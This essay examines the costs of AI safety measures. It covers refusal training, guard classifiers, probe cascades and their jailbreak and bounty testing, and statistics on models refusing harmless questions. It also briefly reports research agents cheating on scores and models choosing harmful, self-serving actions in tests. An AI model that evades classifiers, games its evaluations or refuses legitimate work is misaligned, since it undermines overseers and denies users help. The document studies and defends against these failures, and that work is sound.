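# Which AI safety measures can be made cheap and which stay costly

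## What a safety measure costs and what sharing can remove

Companies that train large AI models take precautions to reduce the harm their models do. They train a model to decline dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones (refusal training). They run a second model that reads prompts and answers and blocks dangerous ones (a guard classifier). They pay people to find ways to make the system fail before the public does. They also guard the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Some developers leave certain skills out of a product or release it later than they could have. People who work on AI safety call the extra money, computing power or time these measures take, compared with building the same system without them, the alignment tax or safety tax.

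A developer may spend less on safety if others do part of the work and give away the results. But even if every safety tool, dataset and paper were free, the developer would still have costs. The cost that remains for each measure is its irreducible cost, which varies greatly from one measure to the next.

The idea of an alignment tax, the added burden of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, is older than today's chatbots. The entry on the term at the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, cites a 2017 page by Eliezer Yudkowsky on added development time, a 2020 talk by Paul Christiano and a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. Contributors to the matching entry on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, warn that the word "tax" can mislead because it covers developer time, extra computing and lost performance as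 well as money. In the best case they describe, alignment doesn't reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to skip it. In the worst case, it eliminates all performance, leaving a choice between an unaligned system and no useful system. They expect reality to fall somewhere between. Christiano's talk described two responses, which are to find the will to accept the tax or to do research that reduces it.

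### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, sorted the costs into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from the early days of ChatGPT. A performance tax is any ability the model loses through alignment. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, such as researcher time, computing and pay for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time from the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from a huge body of text, to a version aligned well enough to release.

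Leike also proposed a way to measure lost performance. If the aligned model scores lower than the unaligned model on a task, it gets more computing per question until it matches the unaligned model's score, for instance by writing several answers and keeping the best. The percentage of extra computing is the tax on that task. Writing two answers every time makes the tax 100%. Writing four answers on one task in ten makes it 30%, since three of the four are extra (Leike's post has 40%, which counts the first answer too). This method is useful because it converts lost quality into a quantity of chips, which have a price. It works badly for refusals, because a model that wrongly declines a chemistry student's question will probably decline it again on further tries.

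His figures for the other two taxes are rough and now dated. They concern InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model that the company trained on human ratings to follow instructions. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. He thought most of that sum depended little on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken similar effort. The time tax for GPT-3 was about nine months, which covered six steps: collecting prompts and example answers, training on them, collecting comparisons between answers, training a model to predict the ratings, training against that model and checking the result. By the time he wrote, OpenAI could do all this in about three months because it could reuse much of the data and code.

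That saving came from reuse inside one company, but sharing between companies also depends on reuse, so it is the best early evidence that giving tools away shortens a timetable. Leike did not expect the saving to last, because more capable models will at some point do work that people struggle to check, and the old training loop will then need to be replaced.

Whether the performance tax is a cost at all is disputed. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to plain models of similar size, and even a 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in human ratings. Those results imply a negative tax, as the LessWrong post *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues. A commenter replied that training on human preferences raises performance because it teaches helpfulness, that leaving out the preference for harmless answers would hardly make a model less capable,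 and that any run-time cost must be positive. The reply looks right for the measures discussed here, because customers' preference for a model that follows instructions does not offset the cost of running a filter or the harm of wrongly refusing a question.

### What can be given away

Any number of developers can use the same method at once. One company reading a paper on refusal training doesn't stop another from reading it, and copying a dataset leaves the owner's copy intact. Economists call such goods non-rival.

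Chips are rival, meaning that a chip in use for one task is unavailable for others. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a leading lab that starts by giving 50 percent of its computing to research on stronger models, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The shares must add up to 100 percent, so any chip moved to safety research comes from one of the other two uses. Engineers' attention is also rival, and a guarded building protects only the servers inside it. Calendar time is the hardest to share. If two developers use the same free recipe for a three-week test, each still waits three weeks. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that a single training run may take weeks or months and may not succeed.

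A safety method that is easy to share is unattractive to pay for first, because the costs are fixed and fall at the start, while much of the benefit goes to firms that paid nothing. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a study from a researcher at an AI insurance company, counts safety research among the things the AI industry underprovides. If Trout is right, companies will not produce enough free tools by themselves, and governments, charities and associations of developers have the most reason to fund them.

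Better engineering can lower costs that sharing doesn't. Anthropic, for example, cut the extra computing its guard classifiers need from 23.7% in an early generation to about 1% in a later one. Developers can also apply expensive safeguards only to dangerous actions. The EA Forum post *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* shows that if a safeguard multiplies the cost of an action by 100 but applies to only 0.1% of actions, it adds roughly 10% to the total. But someone has to identify the dangerous 0.1% beforehand, and the safeguard doesn't cover any dangerous action they miss.

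Engineering may not be able to remove all of the performance loss from a safety measure. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives a formula that splits this loss into two parts. One shrinks towards zero as the model's internal dimension grows, while the other depends on the structure of the data and remains however large the model becomes. The result is mathematical and does not by itself show how large the permanent part is for a real model.

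Agreement among competitors is a third way to lower the cost of a safety measure, though it doesn't reduce the computing required. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers of a model that is 10% more expensive to run can easily switch to a less careful competitor. If a common rule binds every competitor at once, the computing costs stay the same, but customers have no cheaper model to switch to. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes the related argument that competition distorts the costs and benefits of careful development, and proposes that labs coordinate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Companies seem to take this into account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing as a statement that it will accept outside evaluators on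 its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That is a commentator's reading of a legal document, though it fits the incentive not to slow down alone.

### The cost of one measure

Leike's three taxes leave out a distinction that matters for sharing. His development tax combines the invention of a method, which one group can do for everybody, with the work of fitting it to a particular model, which each developer repeats. His performance tax, once he converts it into computing, sits close to the ordinary expense of running a safeguard. Separating these gives five terms:

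total cost = development + adaptation to one's own model + running cost + performance cost + delay cost

or, in symbols, C = D + A + R + P + L.

| Term | What it covers | What a free release does to it | What else can lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development (D) | Inventing and building the measure | Sets it to zero for everyone but the inventor | Nothing else needed |
| Adaptation (A) | Fitting the measure to one's own model and checking the result | Shrinks it | Better engineering |
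| Running cost (R) | Computing and staff each time the model runs | Leaves it | Better engineering |
| Performance cost (P) | Lost usefulness, including harmless requests the model refuses | Leaves it | Better engineering; a common rule limits the loss of customers |
| Delay cost (L) | Value lost because a model arrives late | Removes only the time spent building tools | Faster tests; a common rule limits the loss to rivals |

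D, A and L arise once per model or less often, while R and P build up for as long as the model is in service, so a fair comparison adds them all over the same period. A developer should also count each loss only once. If it buys extra computing to recover lost quality, that expense belongs in R, and P includes only the loss that remains.

Only D goes to zero on release. The adaptation term is easy to underestimate because a free method looks finished. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that one training method, applied to a single model with 4 billion parameters, had very different effects on three tasks. Performance at extracting information stayed within five points of the original, producing structured data got slightly worse, and routing degraded severely. One measure of the method's effect also differed by up to 3.4 times depending on whether the researchers took it on a compressed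 or an uncompressed copy of the model, and without careful scoring they would have reported a collapse that had not happened. The study used synthetic preferences and adjusted only a quarter of the model's layers, so its numbers will not carry over to a commercial system. But a developer who downloads a free training method probably still has to test its effects on their own model, task by task.

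Some methods keep A small by design. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes one that adds synthetic documents to the pretraining data and needs no new algorithm or architecture. According to the paper, developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to implement (small A) and barely reduces general ability (small P). Neither condition rules out a large D, presumably because someone else has already incurred it.

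A safety measure's irreducible cost is what the developer still uses up or gives up after D is removed and A is reduced to what remains when the tools and instructions are free. This can include chips, working hours, guarded floor space, lost customers and days of delay. "Irreducible" here means only that sharing cannot remove the cost. Engineering still might, and the inventor of a design that lowers the cost can publish it, so any figure for an irreducible cost applies only to a particular time. For a guard classifier of the kind Anthropic runs, the figure was 23.7% of inference computing at one time and about 1% later.

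The test also assumes that the free tool still works. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, separates once-and-done problems, such as fire-resistant building materials, from ongoing problems, such as computer security. Once-and-done problems have solutions that people can keep applying at trivial cost, while in ongoing problems each advance in the technology opens new ways to attack it. Most real cases are mixed. For example, error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they still add a little extra data to every message. For an ongoing problem, a free release sets D to zero only until the next generation of models, when somebody has to pay for development again. Cotton-Barratt expects the total safety tax to peak while the research is unfinished and then settle at a long-run level, the cost of applying what is known. The irreducible cost would equal that long-run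 level if research ever ran out of improvements.

### A classifier against a month's delay

An invented firm shows how differently two of the terms behave. It sells $50 billion of AI services a year and spends $15 billion of that on inference, the computing that answers customers' requests. Suppose it adds a guard classifier with the older overhead of 23.7%:

R = 0.237 × $15 billion ≈ $3.6 billion a year.

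With the newer overhead of 1%, the same protection costs about $150 million a year. Now suppose instead that the firm holds back a new model for one month, and that it expected the model to add 20% to sales:

L = (0.20 × $50 billion) ÷ 12 ≈ $0.83 billion.

A year of running the classifier cost as much as a delay of more than four months at the older overhead, and costs as much as a delay of five or six days at the newer one. Engineers cut the classifier's cost by a factor of more than twenty, and once they publish the design, every developer can get the same saving. Sharing tools does not change the $0.83 billion cost of a month's delay, which depends only on the firm's sales, the model's expected contribution and the length of the wait. Shared tools can shorten the wait if the firm was spending the month building them, but not if it was spending the month watching how the model behaves.

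The delay figure is rough. It counts lost sales without subtracting inference costs, which would have been about 30 cents of each dollar, so the loss before other expenses is closer to $0.58 billion. But it also leaves out customers who move to a rival during the month and stay there, which would make the loss larger.

In real accounts, delay costs even more relative to the classifier than it does for the invented firm. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.29 billion and its cost of serving customers as $2.38 billion, about 15% of revenue, compared with 30% at the invented firm. On those figures, six months of a classifier at the older overhead would have cost about $560 million, roughly the same as the $540 million cost of delaying a model worth 20% of sales by one month. The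 cost of delay also rises with revenue, even if the safety work doesn't change. Financial Express reports from the amended prospectus that revenue rose to $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone, and at that rate the same month's delay would cost about $1.1 billion.

These sums may understate the classifier's cost. Tom's Hardware quotes the filing as saying that Anthropic has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it can serve. A firm in that position cannot simply buy 23.7% more computing at the usual price, and the filing notes that short-term capacity typically costs more per unit. If the invented firm had a fixed stock of chips, the older classifier would cut the number of answers it could sell by 19%. If sales revenue fell by the same proportion, the firm would lose $9.6 billion a year instead of $3.6 billion. That is an upper limit, because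 the firm could raise prices or drop its least valuable work first. On the same assumptions, the 1% classifier would cost at most about $0.5 billion a year, which is still less than the cost of a one-month delay.

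## Refusal training: a shared method repeated for each model

Refusal training adds little to the cost of each answer because it doesn't require a second model to monitor the first. Most of the spending comes before release, when developers adapt a known method to the new model. After release, the main drawback is any usefulness the model lost in training.

### How developers train a model to refuse

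Refusal training starts with a written policy on what the model should decline. A list of banned subjects won't work, because people ask about drugs, weapons and self-harm for good reasons as well as bad ones. Anthropic tests its models on 16 policy areas in seven languages. In July 2026, its model Claude Opus 5 scored slightly worse than earlier models. The company traced the gap mainly to answers about illegal drugs and eating disorders that gave more practical detail than harm reduction required. A policy can also judge the model's answer instead of the user's question, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on whether that answer is safe, in place of outright refusal.

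The developer then gathers prompts and good answers to them. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a training method for models that reason at length before answering, needed only 100 harmful prompts at this stage. For each prompt, a stronger model wrote reasoning that assessed the request and explained what was wrong with it, then an answer that declined and suggested something safe. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights of the model being trained to make answers like these more likely.

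Examples cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Developers therefore continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is trained towards the ones that score higher. The scores can come from people who compare pairs of answers, as they did for InstructGPT, or from a grading model that applies written rules. The grader in Sun and colleagues' method scores four things: whether the model checks the request for harm, whether it keeps harmful content out of both its reasoning and its answer, whether the two agree, and whether its advice is useful. Sun and colleagues also included maths and coding problems to maintain those skills, and rewarded the model for answering harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

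Before release, the developer counts how often the model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. It needs both counts, since a model could do well on either one alone by refusing or answering every request.

### What developers can copy

Most of these ingredients are free. *Alignment Pretraining* reused the published recipe of an open model, OLMo 3. The recipe contains 2.15 million example conversations, about 150,000 of them on safety, and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, 26,000 of them on safety. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) released an AI agent that repairs safety failures by fine-tuning a model with little human help. Stronger models can now write the examples and grade the answers, so developers need fewer of the paid human raters whom Leike counted in his development tax.

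| Stage | Free to copy | Repeated for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Other developers' published policies | Decisions about the developer's own products |
| Examples | Datasets and the code that generates them | Choosing examples that suit the model |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Recipes, grading rules, training code | The training run and its tuning |
| Checks | Benchmarks and automated auditing tools | Running the checks and replacing tests that have become too easy |

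Sun and colleagues' experiments show why some work must be repeated for each model. They had each model attempt the candidate prompts, discarded those it already handled well, and sampled from the rest around a difficulty level that depended on the model's size. When they picked prompts at random instead, training did not converge. The final sets ranged from 1,000 prompts for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 15,000 for one with 671 billion. The small models trained for up to 160 steps on eight Nvidia H200 chips, and the largest trained for 500 steps on 1,024 Ascend chips.

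Refusal training can take very little computing for a mid-sized model. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 safety examples in ten minutes on eight H200s, or about 1.3 chip-hours. Staff time for tuning and checking probably costs more.

Some of the work of inventing methods also recurs. OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, that asked for forbidden help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of them, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training techniques. In this respect, refusal training looks like one of Cotton-Barratt's ongoing problems, as computer security is.

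### Ability lost in training

While training the first InstructGPT, OpenAI saw scores fall on some standard tests of question answering and translation, according to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning recovered most of the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later comparison of remedies in which model merging (combining the weights of different versions of a model) worked best, though a slight loss remained.

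The problem returned with reasoning models. Huang and colleagues took a reasoning model and fine-tuned it on one of two safety datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain uses long passages of reasoning. The researchers measured accuracy on three sets of hard maths and science questions and counted harmful answers to 1,000 dangerous prompts.

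| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but erased all its gains from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the model's score by 7 points, and it still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the dangerous prompts. Results varied by model. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on the science questions after SafeChain, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written that dataset, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model lost 8 points and became no safer.

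These losses are probably near the top of the range, because the researchers trained on harmful prompts alone, without the mixing that had helped InstructGPT. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists gentler approaches, such as better safety data and a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

Sun and colleagues claim to eliminate the loss. At each training step their method computes one gradient (a direction in which to adjust the weights) for safety, g_s, and another for reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, the method removes the conflicting part from the safety gradient:

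g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

To a first approximation, the corrected safety update then does not harm reasoning. The remaining error grows with the square of the step size. The guarantee covers only the kinds of reasoning problem in the training mix, so other abilities can still suffer.

Averaged over five tests of maths, coding and knowledge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 45.9% to 47.4%, the 7-billion model slipped from 65.5% to 64.8%, and the 14-billion model rose from 73.4% to 73.8%. The average loss was close to zero, but the 7-billion model dropped 6 points on one of the two coding tests, and the 671-billion model lost 1.3 points on a general knowledge test. Without the gradient correction, the 7-billion model scored 2.5 points lower in maths and 1.2 lower in coding, so the correction is a useful improvement to a method that anyone can copy.

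### Harmless questions refused

Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as a drop in reasoning scores, which leaves out false refusals. On three tests made of harmless prompts that look dangerous, their 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67% of prompts before safety training and 47.67% after. Extra training on harmless prompts nearly removed the reasoning loss, but the model still refused 22.33% of the test prompts, almost five times the original rate. Ordinary customers ask fewer such questions, so they would see a lower refusal rate.

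Commercial models do far better on their developers' own tests. In Anthropic's July 2026 figures, Claude Opus 5 refused 0.09% of prompts on sensitive subjects that it should have answered when used through the API without a system prompt. It refused 0.47% in the claude.ai app, where a system prompt tells the model to take more care. That system prompt also raised the share of harmful requests the model handled safely from 96.34% to 98.54%, a gain of about 2 points, compared with a rise of about 0.4 points in false refusals.

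Better training can make a model handle more harmful requests safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. Called directly, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 handled 97.09% of harmful requests safely and refused 0.03% of harmless ones, compared with 96.65% and 0.59% for Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI claims that Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol in both ways. The trade-off persists in computer security, where the same skills serve defenders and attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, running as an agent without its production safeguards, helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but also refused malicious ones least often.

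Outside tests give less favorable results, though they measure more than refusal training. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 141 protein-design prompts in sets of three. Each set keeps the task the same but changes the target from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous microbe, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. Across 19 models, outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Anthropic's models refused far more than most, but 99.8% of their refusals carried the same policy code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from the access path to the model, such as an external classifier, rather than from the model's weights. xAI's Grok 4.20 was best at separating risky prompts from harmless ones but ranked only seventh for refusals overall, so a high refusal rate may add little safety.

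Refusals matter more as models take on longer jobs. Weidener and colleagues note that one refusal can stop an entire automated research pipeline. If a job includes 100 sensitive but harmless steps and the refusals are independent, about 9% of such jobs would hit at least one refusal at Opus 5's refusal rate of 0.09%, and about 45% would at Sonnet 5's rate of 0.59%.

### Safety lessons during pretraining

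All the training described so far happens after pretraining. The *Alignment Pretraining* experiments, published in January 2026, moved some of it into pretraining. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words), varying only the material about AI. For one model they added synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. In them, an AI faces a high-stakes situation and takes the safe course, often after considering a harmful one.

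The team then gave the models questions with two possible actions, for example whether to build a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals. The model chose the harmful action 45% of the time without the added documents and 9% of the time with them. On questions drawn from safety textbooks, for which the team had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the particular scenarios. The difference remained after ordinary safety training. When the team prompted the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

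The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45%. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining reduced the drop to 2 points. Some individual scores fell further, such as from 85% to 74% on an easy science test. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the team could not repeat the runs, which took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips per model.

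Repeating the method also takes much less computing when the documents are added late in training. One version added only a billion tokens of training at the end, half of them synthetic. After safety training, that model chose the harmful action in 15.2% of cases, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen the documents throughout. If computing grows in proportion to tokens, the extra training would take under 40 of the 20,000 hours. The team has released its synthetic documents, so other developers would not have to generate them.

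This does not replace refusal training. The documents concern an AI's own conduct, such as deception or seeking power, while the safety examples in the OLMo 3 recipe concern people who misuse a model. The evidence also comes from small models answering two-option questions, a very different setting from an agent working on a company's computers.

### When people can no longer judge the answers

Refusal training for familiar harms is already close to free. Developers can copy an existing method at no development cost, adapt it with modest computing, and run it at little cost, although models that reason about safety before every answer use some extra computing each time. The largest remaining drawback is that refusal training makes models less useful, though by less than it used to.

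The main objection is that the shared method may fail on the next generation of models. Reinforcement learning works only if the grader can tell a good answer from a bad one. As Leike warned about the old training loop, if neither people nor a grading model can do this, training rewards answers that merely look safe. Developers would then have to pay to develop a new method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the same problem under the name scalable oversight, the study of how to align models smarter than their human supervisors.

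A study that Anthropic released in August 2026 suggests that AI could do much of that development. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and testing them on a small open model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one H200 GPU. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model and never saw the test questions. The researchers used a separate benchmark, which the agents didn't know about, to check whether the improvement carried over.

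It did so for all ten failures, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. On deception they closed 85%, compared with an average of 20% for proposals from six human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

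The agents are still cheap compared with human researchers. Each agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960. The study paid its human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a proposal that took the full eight hours allowed.

The claim that these fixes left general ability intact is weaker. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, which would matter to a company selling the model. The methods still passed the study's capability check because its tests had only 200 to 300 questions each, too few to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

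Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a model closer to a commercial product, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, the weaker model, spent about 60 hours writing training data for it. This time the researchers rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the ten failures or increased false refusals. The best remaining solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 was optimising the same automated audit that produced the score, so the 65% may overstate the improvement. Even so, 60 hours is far less than the three months that Leike said the whole process took in the early days of ChatGPT.

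None of this settles the objection, because the researchers chose failures that existing tests can measure. Without a test for a failure, an agent has no score to improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some failures may appear only during days of autonomous work, which would make each experiment much slower. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and a more capable agent might hide cheating better.

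The missing test is already a practical problem. In September 2026, after an investigation of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour. Developers can now train against that failure cheaply, but only because the incidents revealed it.

Research on supervision may also become cheaper. Anthropic had AI agents work on training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising a smarter system, and found that the agents outperformed human researchers. If that result carries over to models whose work people cannot check, the next round of development could be inexpensive too. Developers would still need to confirm that the agents had solved the problem, which becomes harder as models improve.

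## Classifiers and monitors that check a model while it runs

Refusal training works inside the model, so a jailbreak that gets past it meets no further obstacle. A guard classifier adds a separate check, but the developer pays to run it every time somebody uses the model. In 2025 this cost was high enough to hold back adoption, but by early 2026 Anthropic had almost eliminated it for chat. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, are still expensive to monitor. OpenAI uses roughly one chip to monitor its agents for every five chips that run them.

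### How a guard classifier works

Developers train a guard classifier from written rules. Anthropic's rules, which it calls a constitution, allow its Claude models to help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the chemical weapons treaty. A language model turns the rules into example conversations, some allowed and some forbidden, and the developer fine-tunes a small language model to tell them apart. In use, the classifier scores every conversation. When the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the prompt or stops the answer partway through.

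Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless conversations, so developers choose the threshold by running the classifier on ordinary traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper behind Anthropic's 2026 system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set most thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

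Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. The researchers estimated the computing overhead at 23.7% by applying typical costs per token to a sample of real queries. They assumed an efficient set-up, so a less careful developer would probably have had a higher overhead.

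### How Anthropic cut the cost

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a failure as serious if an attack got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Extra computing (last generation = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious failures found |
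|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious traffic to a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| A probe that passes suspicious traffic to a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

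Some answers look harmless on their own but dangerous when read with the prompt. Checking the two together halved the rate of serious failures but raised the cost by 50%, because a larger model now had to read every answer as well as every prompt.

The team then built a classifier cascade, in which a small classifier that is cheap to run screens every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger, better classifier. The larger classifier makes the final decision, so a false alarm from the small one uses a little extra computing but doesn't annoy the customer. The developer can therefore set the small classifier to flag conversations on slight evidence, and a weak model is good enough.

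This cut the cost by a factor of 5.4, but only part of the saving came from the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold saving to a newer version of the larger classifier and more efficient ways of running it.

The cascade's remaining cost was mostly the screen. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the larger one, and it read everything, while the larger one read about 10% of the traffic. Compared with running the larger classifier on every conversation, the cost was

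1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43,

and the screen accounted for 77% of it. Further savings on the larger classifier would have made little difference, so the team looked for a cheaper screen.

They found one in the model they were guarding. A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, at every one of its layers, and it has to compute them anyway to write the next word. An activation probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

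p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the activations at the current token, W is the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With L layers and d activations per layer, this takes about 2Ld operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each activation. The paper's example has 46 layers of 4,096 activations, which takes about 377,000 operations. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

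Training the probe took some care. The training labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to judge each token as the model writes it. A harmful conversation and a harmless one can open with the same words, and under ordinary training the probe would learn to give that shared opening a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. They also weighted the training error at each token t by

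w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

where z_t is the averaged score at that token, the sum covers every token s in the conversation, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so it can call an innocent opening innocent without penalty. A confident false alarm gets a lot of weight, which makes sense because a single alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

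The probe let through roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts. It beat the small classifier and almost matched the larger one. The probe and the larger classifier made different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

In the final system, the probe reads all traffic using almost no compute and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. This cuts compute from about 43% to 5.5% of what running the larger classifier on all traffic would take. That eightfold reduction matches the drop from 27.8 to 3.5 in the table. If the last-generation system still added 23.7% to the model's computing, the final system would add 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. Anthropic gives a figure of roughly 1%.

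That 1% applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large model. The classifier uses about the same number of chips whichever model wrote the text, so it would add about 5% on a model that costs a fifth as much to run.

Refusals fell by less than the 87% Anthropic announced. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with 0.38%, the increase in refusals measured in 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a last-generation system for the 2026 comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production queries, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. Replacing the small classifier with a probe cut the computing by seven-eighths but blocked about 14 more queries in every 100,000.

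The evidence that the final system is also the hardest to break is weaker. Testers found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. At the cascade's failure rate they would have found between one and two, so the counts don't show which design is harder to break. The tests also used different bounty rules and guarded different Claude models. Still, an eightfold saving brought no visible loss of protection, and nobody in the programme found a method that got all eight questions answered. Experts outside the programme did find such methods against the earlier cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

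Researchers outside Anthropic have also studied this idea. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's Gemini models, traces it to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a quick test rejected the vast majority of candidates before slower ones examined the rest. It also cites an earlier finding that a probe backed by a language-model classifier keeps most of the classifier's accuracy and costs little more to run than the probe alone. Other researchers have built cascades entirely from probes of increasing complexity.

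### What a free release delivers

A developer with a small budget can start with a ready-made guard model. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are free to download. Most of them sort text into harm categories that their makers chose. OpenAI's model takes a written policy along with the text and reasons about whether the text breaks it. A developer can change the policy without retraining the model, but the reasoning makes each check slower and more expensive.

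A downloaded guard adds proportionally more to running costs when the developer's model is small. Cunningham and colleagues use a rule of thumb of two operations per parameter for each token. By that rule, a 4-billion-parameter guard that reads everything adds about 15% to the computing of a 27-billion-parameter model, but only 1.5% to that of a model ten times larger. Attackers can also download a public guard and practise against it in private, which they can't do with a developer's own unpublished classifier.

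The published design of the probe cascade is probably worth more than a finished guard because it also cuts the running cost. The paper gives the training formula, the averaging window, the share of traffic to escalate and the weights for combining the two scores (0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier). A competent team could rebuild the system from these details but would still have to do three kinds of work itself.

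Another developer would have to train its own probe, because the weights in Anthropic's probe work only with the activations of one Claude model. Each new model needs a new probe, but training one is a small expense. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their training conversations, and adding more did not help.

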